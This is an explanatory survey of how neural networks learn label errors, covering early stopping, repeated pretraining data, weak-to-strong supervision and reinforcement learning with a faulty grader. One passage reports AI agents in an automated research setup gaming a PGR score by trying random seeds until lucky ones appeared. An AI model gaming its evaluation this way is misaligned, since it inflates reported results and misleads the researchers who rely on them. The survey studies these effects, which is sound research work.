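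The models also alternated between judging claims by whether they were true and judging them by whether they sounded true. This is close to the difference between learning the correct pattern and learning a rater's bias. Wen and colleagues suggest that general solutions compete for limited capacity with shallow ones that the model learned early, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which kind the model uses. Averaging several checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

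Keeping an earlier checkpoint can give better results in these conditions. Wen and colleagues used their tests to pick a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and compared it with one at 4.9 trillion that had done badly on them. After the same further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the later one scored 29.8%. The earlier one also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint. But the behavior disappears and returns within 40 billion tokens, so there is no single clear window for stopping. A developer also needs questions with known answers to find the good checkpoints.

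### When text runs short

Developers now have more computing power than they can use on new high-quality text, so they are repeating data again. A model then trains on an isolated error in every epoch, as the digit networks did. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which about four epochs of repeated data were nearly as good as new text, and gains remained useful up to about 16 epochs and ended at 40.

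Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models to measure the cost of going further. In the simplest version of their formula, repetition adds a penalty to the loss of

P · R · N/U,

where R is the number of epochs after the first, N the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and P a constant that they fit to the data. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and so does halving the amount of text. With one fixed budget, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs did better than one with 700 million trained for ten. Weight decay ten times the usual strength reduced the constant by about 70%.

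The best stopping point depends on the model as well as the data. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models for multiple passes over small samples of web text, without weight decay. For a model with 85 million parameters, the loss on held-out text was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. On a sample of 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

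Their theory shows that this rise doesn't require any wrong labels. They analyze a simplified model with a fixed set of random features and train only the weights on those features. When the number of features equals the number of examples, part of the expected test error eventually grows with the square root of training time. That part comes from differences between models with different random features, so averaging the predictions of E such models divides it by E.

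The best time to stop can then move later. It grows in proportion to E or E^(2/3), or levels off, depending on how the correct answer is spread over the features. In the language-model experiments, averaging also lowered the loss and delayed the best stopping point. These stopping laws assume correct labels. Yang and colleagues separately treat label noise, which adds another source of error to the equations.

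A developer who repeats pretraining data can find where the loss on held-out text is lowest without any clean labels. Stopping there helps against isolated errors, because memorizing a garbled passage doesn't help a model predict new text. It doesn't help against a mistake common across most of the web, because the held-out text contains it too.

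## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

Nobody can count all the mistakes in web text, so it is hard to tell when a language model starts to learn them. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a large model on a smaller model's labels for data whose true labels they have. They can then count the smaller model's mistakes, which are largely systematic because they depend on what it has and hasn't learned. This tests early stopping on errors that a model could learn as a rule and that nobody designed for the purpose.

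### How much of the gap a student closes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this setup at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tune a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on true labels for half of a dataset, and then use it to label the other half. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they also fine-tune a copy of the larger model on true labels, and its accuracy serves as a ceiling. The main measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

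PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from true labels. In one of their image experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student reached 64.2% on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% on true labels, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42%. A student with a higher PGR isn't necessarily more accurate. A smaller student had a PGR of 58%, although it reached only 60.7% on AlexNet's labels, because it reached only 63.7% on true labels.

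The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Nearly all students beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In reward modeling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The "true" labels in that task were people's preferences, which also contain errors.

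### Accuracy that peaks before the first epoch ends

The reward-modeling students trained for one epoch, so each comparison appeared only once. When the supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy on the true labels usually rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the epoch ended.

The student saw each comparison only once, so memorizing individual labels can't explain this fall. The student was learning how the supervisor judges, including its mistakes. With unlimited data, as in the single-pass derivation, it would copy the supervisor perfectly and its PGR would be zero. A large gap also gives the student more accuracy to lose, because complete imitation brings any student down to its supervisor's accuracy.

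Burns and colleagues measured the loss by finding the point in training where each student did best on the true test labels. In reward modeling, stopping there typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points compared with training to the end. On the language tasks, where training lasted two epochs, it raised PGR by 15 points.

Another rule, which doesn't need true labels, is to stop training when the student agrees best with the supervisor's labels on held-out examples. On the language tasks, this rule captured only about a third of the available gain and fell 10 points short of the best possible stopping point. The held-out labels are a noisy validation set because they contain the same supervisor's mistakes.

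Burns and colleagues call using true labels to decide when to stop "cheating" and don't propose it as a method. In the situation the experiment imitates, people may be unable to supply true labels. Choosing the stopping point and scoring it with the same labels can also make the gain look slightly larger than it is.

The rule is still useful for measuring how much of a student's shortfall comes from training too long. In reward modeling, it added 5 points to a PGR of roughly 10%, which left most of the gap open, so training too long was not the main problem. PGR rose further, to between 30% and 40%, when Burns and colleagues first trained the models to predict the text of the chats, without any preference labels, and then stopped by true labels.

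They also found a way to reduce the damage without stopping. Their confidence loss trains the student on a mixture of two targets:

(1 − α) · CE(student, supervisor's label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer).

CE is cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from 0 to at most 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student starts by following the supervisor and later gives more weight to its own answers, even where they contradict the supervisor. This method relies on the same learning-speed gap as early stopping, because the student's answers are worth reinforcing only if it learns the correct pattern before it learns the supervisor's errors.

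With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the choice of stopping point matter less. For large gaps between supervisor and student, the advantage of stopping by true labels over stopping by the supervisor's labels shrank from 15 points to about 5. But the method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it didn't help on every task.

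### Which mistakes students copy

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as measured by how often the two agreed on test questions the supervisor had got wrong. This surprised them, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels and was trained to match them. The result is compatible with the falling accuracy in reward modeling, since a large student can lose more accuracy from its peak than a small one and still end up with fewer copied mistakes.

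Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters, using science questions and a student that could reproduce its supervisor exactly. Both were simple classifiers that used one language model's internal features, but the supervisor had only some of those features and the student had all of them. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, and the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy because it averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

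How quickly students learned the errors also depended on the kind of error. In another test, Burns and colleagues started from true labels and flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's error rate. When they flipped the labels of the longest examples, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real supervisor's errors. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real supervisor's labels, students improved for a while and then began to imitate the errors. Early stopping therefore has the least time to work against errors like the raters' bias toward long answers.

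In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046.

Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may be too optimistic because their student models had not been trained to predict what a smaller model would say. Future models learn from human writing, so they will probably be very good at predicting what people will say. Such a model could learn its human raters' mistakes quickly, leaving little or no window for early stopping.

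A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes can still represent the correct answers internally, as did the network that classified whales as fish. On a group of language tasks, training only a final classifier on true labels gave an average accuracy of 72%, and fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned models on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included, and then trained only the final classifier on true labels, average accuracy was 78%.

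### Newer models

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the setup at Anthropic with newer open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict chat preferences, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days.

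The agents couldn't see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from those labels. This gave them some of the same advantage as stopping by true labels, and some agents exploited it by trying random seeds until they found lucky ones. The gains also didn't carry over to a production model. The researchers tried one method, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4, and accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

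Several of the successful methods used the student's existing knowledge, for example by checking whether its preference stayed the same when two answers were swapped. Another, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student for two epochs on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then for three epochs on all the labels at half the learning rate. These scores were measured after training ended, so they don't show whether accuracy in newer models still peaks before the end of the first epoch.

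### When early stopping is essential

The equations for fast and slow patterns explain why a student may have to stop early to beat its supervisor. Let f be the correct output and e the supervisor's error, so the student trains on f + e. If the student has fixed features and unlimited examples, then after time t it has learned a share 1 − exp(−λ_i t) of pattern i. Its remaining error on that pattern is

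exp(−λ_i t) · f_i − (1 − exp(−λ_i t)) · e_i.

As t grows, the first term goes to zero and the second approaches −e_i. A student of any size that can represent the supervisor's outputs therefore ends up with exactly the supervisor's errors.

Suppose the correct output lies along a pattern with λ = 1 and size 1, and the supervisor's error lies along one with λ = 0.02 and size 0.5. The supervisor's squared error is 0.25. The student's is about 0.002 at t = 4 and 0.10 at t = 50, and it approaches 0.25 with further training. If the supervisor instead outputs only half of the correct pattern, its squared error is also 0.25, but the student can't do better at any stopping time, because its output rises from 0 toward 0.5 and never exceeds it.

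In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues proved that a student network can outperform its weaker supervisor, and that early stopping makes this possible. Both are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The supervisor has few units and learns from unlimited correct data, while the student has many more units and is trained only on the supervisor's labels.

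They also prove a limit for a much broader class of models, including students with pretrained features. The student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does, and even a strong student can't become accurate by learning from a supervisor that is slightly better than chance. In these models, stopping at the right time removes only some of the supervisor's error.

### When limited data can replace early stopping

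Medvedev and colleagues' student trains on the loss averaged over all possible inputs, so it has complete information about the supervisor's outputs, and only the length of training limits how much it copies. But when a student has a limited number of labels, many functions fit all of them, and the one it learns may be right on new inputs where the supervisor would be wrong.

In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied a two-layer network trained on labels from a linear network. Each input has two patches with signals about its class and one patch of random noise. Some signals are easy to learn and others are hard. The linear network can learn only the easy signals, so it has to guess when both signals are hard. The two-layer network can learn both kinds from inputs that have one of each, which the linear network labels correctly because of the easy signal.

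Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, the student at some point in training gives the true class of every training example, including those the supervisor mislabeled, and is almost always right on new inputs. They don't prove what happens afterwards, but in their simulations the student's accuracy often fell back to the supervisor's level or below. Their explanation is that once the student fits the correct labels, the mislabeled hard examples dominate the updates and undo what it learned about the hard signals.

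With scarce data, the student fits its labels mostly by memorizing the noise patches. It can still beat its supervisor after fitting every label if it has enough examples to learn the hard signals too. With fewer examples, its error remains comparable to the supervisor's. In the simulations, the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%.

| Examples the supervisor labeled | Student's accuracy on new inputs |
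|---|---|
| 75 | Stays close to the supervisor's |
| 2,000 | Ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | Becomes nearly perfect early, then falls |

An experiment with modified MNIST digits showed a similar but weaker pattern. After 300 epochs without early stopping, students trained on 500 examples were 1.4 percentage points less accurate than their supervisors. Those trained on 1,000 were 2.4 points more accurate, and those trained on 2,500 were 0.7 points more accurate. Results varied by more than a point between repeated runs, so the drop in the students' advantage from 1,000 to 2,500 examples is uncertain.

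The number of labels can matter even when the student has no advantage over its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student and a supervisor that are linear models with the same features and that both fit their training labels exactly. A student with m labels can learn only within the m directions that its examples span, and this limit can keep out more of the supervisor's noise than of the correct pattern. The student misses too much of the correct pattern if it has too few labels, and learns the supervisor's noise if it has too many. The range of m that works depends on the noise level and on how unevenly the inputs vary across directions.

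Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which the student's advantage eventually shrank toward zero as more examples labeled by the same supervisor were added. A developer therefore can't assume that more labels from a weak supervisor will help, and stopping early matters more as the number of labels grows.

A penalty on large weights can also replace early stopping, but its use is limited in plain ridge regression. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed supervisors and students that both use ridge regression, on inputs that vary equally in every direction. The student can outperform its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was weaker than optimal, which the student's own penalty can correct. Since early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty, it should help in this setting mainly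 when the supervisor overfitted.

Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can beat even a well-tuned supervisor if the student's penalty is lighter on the directions that matter for the task. They suggest that better pretraining could give the student this advantage. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the effect of pretraining using hundreds of checkpoints from two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. In their theory, a pretrained student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. If accuracy stalls without falling, stopping early saves computing power but doesn't make the student more accurate. However, the theory only gives an upper limit on the student's error, so it doesn't rule out a decline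 in accuracy like the one in reward modeling.

### What a student inherits from its supervisor

A supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine how good its student will be. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. They describe training as an operator T that turns labels into the student's predictions. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early is one example, provided that the developer sets the stopping time without looking at the labels. The student's error is

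T(f + e) − f = Te − (I − T)f,

where I is the operator that leaves its input unchanged. The supervisor's error e matters only after training has filtered it, as Te, and (I − T)f is what the student would still miss with correct labels. In the numerical example above, stopping at t = 4 passes on 8% of an error with λ = 0.02 but 98% of one with λ = 1.

Li and Cai give an example with two cases. The supervisor's average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise if the student's error would be 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisor's error is the sum of two parts, 4 and 1. A student that inherits only the smaller part has an error of 3, which is lower than its supervisor's, while one that inherits only the larger part has an error of 6, which is higher.

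A developer can't always determine from unlabeled data which case applies. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisors and students, but different correct answers. One student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's in the first situation and 1 higher in the second. Only clean labels can distinguish the two situations, but a developer may not need many. The number needed to choose among m supervisors depends on the directions in which the candidate students differ, and there are at most m − 1 of these, however many features the students have.

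The same algebra applies to two checkpoints of one student. If their predictions are s_1 and s_2, the difference in their squared errors is

‖s_1‖² − ‖s_2‖² − 2⟨f, s_1 − s_2⟩,

where the brackets stand for the average product over all inputs. A developer can calculate the first two terms from unlabeled inputs. The last term depends on the correct answers, but only on inputs where the checkpoints disagree, so those are the inputs on which clean labels are most useful.

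## Whether very large networks still need to stop early

Most of the experiments that show a clear stopping window used small networks. A larger network can fit any set of labels more easily, but whether it needs early stopping more depends on how soon it fits the errors, whether fitting them lowers its accuracy on new inputs, and whether the errors reappear on inputs that resemble the mislabeled ones. A network can do badly on one of these and well on another. Du and colleagues' addition models, for example, memorized nearly every wrong sum and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

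### Larger networks memorize in fewer passes

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens. They counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top guess at that point in the training text, and recorded how many passes through the text each model needed to memorize 90% of the tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes, even when all sizes used the same learning rate.

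This measure includes words that any good model would guess, so it overstates memorization in the strict sense. But models of every size reached 40% within a few passes, and size mattered mainly at higher thresholds, where the remaining tokens are hard to predict and would include isolated errors. The pattern differed slightly for models trained to fill in masked words on the same text, where the larger models started more slowly but reached high percentages sooner.

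The difference between small and large models can be much larger for whole documents. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized fewer than 1% of the test documents word for word after six passes, while two models with 70 billion parameters memorized 47% and 67%. A model with 405 billion parameters could reproduce over 10% of a control set before the experiment began. It then memorized new documents more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, probably because all the models used the same training settings.

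Such settings can even reverse the trend. *TRAP* (2026) compares models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and finds that, with a fixed training recipe, size mostly changes how fast they memorize. When the largest model trained at a tenth of the smallest model's learning rate, it appeared to memorize less.

These studies use ordinary text, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* leaves open whether its findings apply to wrong labels. Larger networks also memorized faster in the arithmetic experiments in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, which do include wrong labels. Montanari and Urbani's theory instead predicts that overfitting starts later in wider networks, but it assumes that wider networks get proportionally more data.

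The stopping window depends on the ratio between how fast a network learns the correct pattern and how fast it memorizes. A larger network may do both faster, so faster memorization doesn't by itself close the window. Tirumala and colleagues also found that larger models had memorized more of their training text by the time their predictions on new text began to get worse, which suggests that large models can memorize more before it does any harm.

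### Deep networks that did best after fitting every random label

In an October 2026 experiment, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested whether fitting random labels harms a large network at all. The training set held 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, plus 1,400 automobiles, each labeled "cat" or "dog" by a coin toss. They tracked the network's error on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs, and the share of automobiles whose random label it had not yet reproduced.

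The experiments compared networks with two, four and six layers, two deeper residual networks, and a network whose internal features stayed fixed at random values. Each type came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable parameters per training example. The networks with trainable features were trained for 1,500 epochs, and most results are averages over about 30 runs.

As with the digit classifier, the accuracy of the fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower networks on cats and dogs peaked and then fell as they fitted the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted every random label, and it hardly fell afterward, so stopping them early would not have visibly improved their accuracy.

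The number of parameters alone doesn't explain the difference. The digit network in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment had about 11 parameters per training image, close to the ratio for the middle-sized network here, and lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when trained to the end. Depth seems to matter as well, though the two experiments also differ in their images, errors and type of network.

The automobiles make the test easier in one respect, because they look nothing like cats or dogs and a network could memorize their labels without changing how it classifies animals. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with the random labels on cats and dogs. Random labels are correct half the time, so about a tenth of all the training labels were wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again did best after fitting every random label. Some of them then visibly lost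 accuracy, though less than the shallow networks did.

That loss largely disappeared with a training recipe closer to common practice, which used cross-entropy, randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and a learning rate that fell over time. Five types of network, each with about 2.7 million parameters, fitted all the random labels and stayed close to their best accuracy. In tests with automobiles, a residual network's accuracy declined little late in training even when 80% of the labels were random, although the accuracy it reached varied widely with the conditions.

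Two features of the experiments limit these results. All runs in the main comparison used the same training set, so the variation between them reflects only the starting weights and the order of the examples. Also, although the networks gave every automobile its recorded label, they never reached strict interpolation, because their training loss was still above zero and falling.

### A model in which training to the end is best

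To find out how fitting random labels could be harmless, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analyzed a kernel method. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. A straight boundary through the center divides them into two classes, labeled +1 and −1. A fraction e of the training labels are set at random to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the rest are correct.

When d and the number of examples are both large, the table of similarities between training examples is approximately

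K = A²C + B²I,

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the results. C contains the ordinary linear similarities between inputs, and A sets the strength of this linear component, which learns the boundary between the classes. I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for all the higher-order components of the kernel, and B sets their strength. Because it makes each example more similar only to itself, the model can use it to change its output on one training example while barely affecting any other input.

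Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that early stopping helps if A/B is greater than

c = [π/(2(1 − e)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

If A/B is at most c, the test error keeps falling until the model has fitted every label. With 10% random labels, e is 0.1 and π/(2 × 0.81) is 1.939, so c is 1/√(1.939 − 1), or about 1.03. Stopping early is therefore worthwhile only if the linear component is more than about 1.03 times as strong as the higher-order one.

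The formula is clearer in terms of R = 2(1 − e)²/π, the share of the variation in the labels that a linear function of the input can explain. Then c² = R/(1 − R), the ratio of explained to unexplained variation. With 10% random labels, R is 0.52 and the ratio is 1.06. At the threshold, the kernel's strengths in the two components have this same ratio. R is only 0.64 even when every label is correct, because a linear function can't reproduce the jump from −1 to +1 at the boundary.

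The threshold falls as the share of random labels rises, to 0.83 when 20% are random and 0.44 when 50% are. For a kernel with A/B = 0.9, training to the end is best when 10% of the labels are random, but stopping early is best when 20% are. Whether stopping early helps does not depend on the number of training examples, though the size of the benefit does.

The reason lies in how the trained model treats new inputs. Suppose a pattern has eigenvalue s in C. On the training examples, the model eventually fits the pattern completely. On new inputs, it keeps only a fraction

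s/(s + B²/A²).

This is the formula for ridge regression with a penalty of B²/A². The higher-order component therefore acts as a built-in penalty on the model's general predictions, while the model fits the rest of each label with a narrow correction around that example. Early stopping can partly compensate if the built-in penalty is too weak, but otherwise it only makes the model learn less of the correct pattern.

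The proof concerns the directions the model learns last, which have the smallest eigenvalues. Above the threshold, these directions add more noise per unit of signal than the earlier ones did, so the error eventually rises, while below it they add less and the error keeps falling.

Even where early stopping helps, the gain may be small. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová plotted the gain for a kernel with A/B of about 0.73. There was none with less than about 26% random labels. Above that level, the gains marked on the plot ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

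A model that doesn't need early stopping isn't necessarily good. A kernel far below the threshold improves until the end of training but finishes with a higher error than one exactly at the threshold. No other kernel in the family does as well as the one at the threshold, whenever its training is stopped. A kernel above the threshold can match that error with a ridge penalty of the right strength, but early stopping always leaves its error slightly higher. Choosing the penalty by formula requires knowing how many labels are random.

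The theory shows that harmless memorization is possible, but it doesn't explain the deep networks. It uses fixed similarities between inputs, while deep networks learn their own. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say that nobody yet knows how training would produce a similar balance. The proof also assumes that the boundary between the classes has no special relation to the directions in which inputs vary most. Real image labels may well have such a relation, which could change the threshold.

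Earlier theory of networks that learn features favored early stopping. In Montanari and Urbani's two-layer networks, feature unlearning eventually raises the test error to about that of a kernel method whose features don't depend on the data. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* supports its two-stage theory with an experiment on a deeper convolutional network. The network was trained on images of airplanes and automobiles, and each label was flipped with a probability of 20%. At first, the network's predictions relied on features such as wings and the outlines of cars, but by epoch 81 they relied partly on noise in the background. Both theories cover only shallow networks, and they agree with the October 2026 results for those networks.

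### Test error that falls twice

Test error can also fall, rise as the network starts to fit the annotation errors, and then fall again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. A developer who stops at the first rise misses the second fall, which may or may not reach a lower error than the first.

*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that test error in ResNet18, a residual network, fell throughout training when all labels were correct. With 10% random label noise, wider versions showed strong double descent, but the first low point in test error was lower than the second, so early stopping still did better than training to the end. In another range of conditions, stopping at the first low point did worse than training to the end. A simplified linear model in the paper predicts that double descent disappears in sufficiently large networks,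 but none of the ResNet18s tested were large enough to show this.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) argues that double descent over time, in which error reaches two low points during training, arises when several ordinary overfitting curves, each with its own low point, overlap and add up. A common earlier explanation was that longer training makes a network effectively more complex. The overlap can happen in networks of any size, so double descent over time does not show that a network is large enough to train without stopping early.

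Double descent can also occur as networks get larger. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, fully trained networks did worst on new sums when they were just large enough to fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Beyond that size, larger networks did better or no worse. With stronger weight decay, the worst size was larger. The networks compared here were all fully trained, so the comparison doesn't show whether stopping any of them earlier would have given better results.

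### Overfitting that does limited harm

Researchers call overfitting benign if a model fits every label, including the wrong ones, yet its error on new inputs approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that most neural networks don't meet this standard. They call overfitting tempered if the error levels off above the lowest possible value but below the error of random guessing, and catastrophic if the model ends up no better than guessing.

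A method that copies the label of the nearest training example illustrates tempered overfitting. Suppose two classes are easy to tell apart and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random. However large the training set, the nearest example has a wrong label 20% of the time, so the method misclassifies 20% of new inputs. If it instead takes a majority vote among more and more neighbors as the training set grows, the error approaches zero.

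Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide residual network to separate animals from vehicles, with some labels flipped, until it fitted every label. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and the extra error remained as they enlarged the training set. They call this tempered overfitting, and they call overfitting benign if the extra error vanishes as the training set grows. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, overfitting was tempered when they trained a network to the end but benign when they trained the same network for a single epoch. They concluded that early stopping makes overfitting benign.

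This is hard to reconcile with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's finding that large networks gain nothing from stopping. The difference is partly that the test for benign overfitting compares a fully trained model with the best possible one, while Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared it with earlier versions of itself. A network whose accuracy levels off early because of label errors could be tempered and still gain nothing from stopping. But this doesn't explain why early-stopped networks came close to the best possible accuracy in one set of experiments and had no advantage in the other. The two groups used different classes, amounts of data and training methods, so a direct test would have to train the same networks on both tasks.

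The number of input dimensions may also matter. Many proofs of benign overfitting require more dimensions than examples, whereas Mallinar and colleagues keep the number of dimensions, d, fixed and let the number of examples grow. For the kernels that describe very wide networks, they find that the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar gradual change for a class of simple networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel theory lets d grow with the number of examples, which may be why fitting random labels does so little harm there.

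Depth alone doesn't guarantee benign overfitting. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that deep networks with binary weights overfit in a tempered way when they fit noisy labels perfectly. Those networks differ from ones trained by gradient descent, so the proof doesn't contradict the October 2026 results.

### Errors that reappear on similar inputs

Average accuracy can hide errors that affect only one group of inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labeled the CIFAR-10 photographs "animal" or "object" but mislabeled 30% of the cats as "object", so only 3% of all training labels were wrong. They then trained a wide residual network until it fitted every label.

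The network mislabeled roughly 30% of new cats as objects and classified the other animals about as well as before. The training labels didn't identify which animals were cats, so the network had learned to recognize the affected group by itself. The best answer for every cat was still "animal", since 70% of the training cats had that label, but the network behaved as if it drew its answers at random from the labels on the training cats.

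In a further test, Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled a fraction of one CIFAR-10 class as another, varying the fraction from 0 to 100%. The network mislabeled new images of that class at close to the same rate. The best possible classifier would have mislabeled none of them when less than half of the training labels were changed, and all of them when more than half were.

They conjecture that this holds for any group of inputs that the network could learn to recognize. If L(x) is the group that input x belongs to, f(x) the network's answer and y the recorded label, then a fully fitted network gives

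(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y)

on new inputs, where ≈ means that the two sides have nearly the same distribution. They proved this for the nearest-example method under mild conditions, and found it in neural networks, kernel methods and decision trees.

Early stopping prevented these errors. A residual network stopped early did not label 30% of the training cats as objects, so it did not mislabel new cats at that rate either. When Nakkiran and Bansal spread the wrong labels over several classes, the network's mistakes on training and new images grew together during training. Most of the cats were labeled correctly, so the network had a correct pattern to learn first. But every airplane on the ground was labeled wrong, and the network learned those errors at the start.

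This problem may be worse for more capable networks. A simpler, fully connected network could not tell cats from dogs well enough to confine its errors to cats. A better network can recognize narrower groups, so it can reproduce mistakes that annotators make only on those groups. Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' errors, but most trained for only one or two epochs and were far from fitting their labels completely.

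The cat-and-dog experiment could not have detected errors of this kind, because its test set contained no automobiles. If Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture holds there, the large networks would have labeled new automobiles as cats or dogs roughly at random, while their measured accuracy stayed high. Neither label was correct for an automobile, but in a medical dataset the affected group might be patients with one rare condition, for whom a correct label does exist.

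Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's result concerns random labels, image classifiers and average accuracy. It gives a developer some reason to train a large image classifier without stopping early when the wrong labels are isolated mistakes. It doesn't show that a large language model can safely fit mistakes its raters share, which the model would repeat on new questions of the same kind.

Combining several networks can remove some of the errors without early stopping. Nakkiran and Bansal found that when fully fitted networks vote on each answer, their combined answers come much closer to those of the best possible classifier than any single network's do. If each network has an independent 30% chance of calling a given cat an object, a majority of 11 networks would do so about 8% of the time. Voting can't help when most of the labels in a group of examples are wrong, and it helps less when the networks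 tend to make the same mistakes.

Nakkiran and Bansal also noticed that two networks trained on separate data agree with each other about as often as each one matches the test labels, so a developer could estimate accuracy without labels. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) derives this property from calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) finds that this calibration gets worse as the networks disagree more, and warns that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

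Annotation errors add a further difficulty, because agreement between two networks estimates how often each would match new labels like the ones it trained on, errors included. If two networks each independently mislabel 30% of cats as objects, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cats. Each would also match 58% of new cat labels with the same error rate. But each is right about 70% of the cats, and a network that made no mistakes on cats would match 70% of those labels.

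## Long reinforcement-learning runs with a faulty grader

In the experiments so far, the model had no influence on which errors its training data contained, but in reinforcement learning it writes the answers it trains on. If the grader rewards some kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common in later batches, where it earns still more reward. A flaw in the grader does no harm, however, if the model never writes an answer that triggers it.

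Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, a common way to train language models. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often four or eight, and the grader gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

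Suppose a behavior appears in a share x of the answers to a question, and the grader accepts answers with the behavior more often than answers without it. Let D be the difference between the two acceptance rates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for wrong answers that also applies to any such behavior:

dx/dt = η (D/σ) x²(1 − x)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards on that question. One factor of x(1 − x) comes from GRPO's comparison of answers with and without the behavior, which requires both kinds. The other comes from the way a language model turns internal scores into probabilities, since the same change in a score moves a probability near 50% more than one near 0 or 100%.

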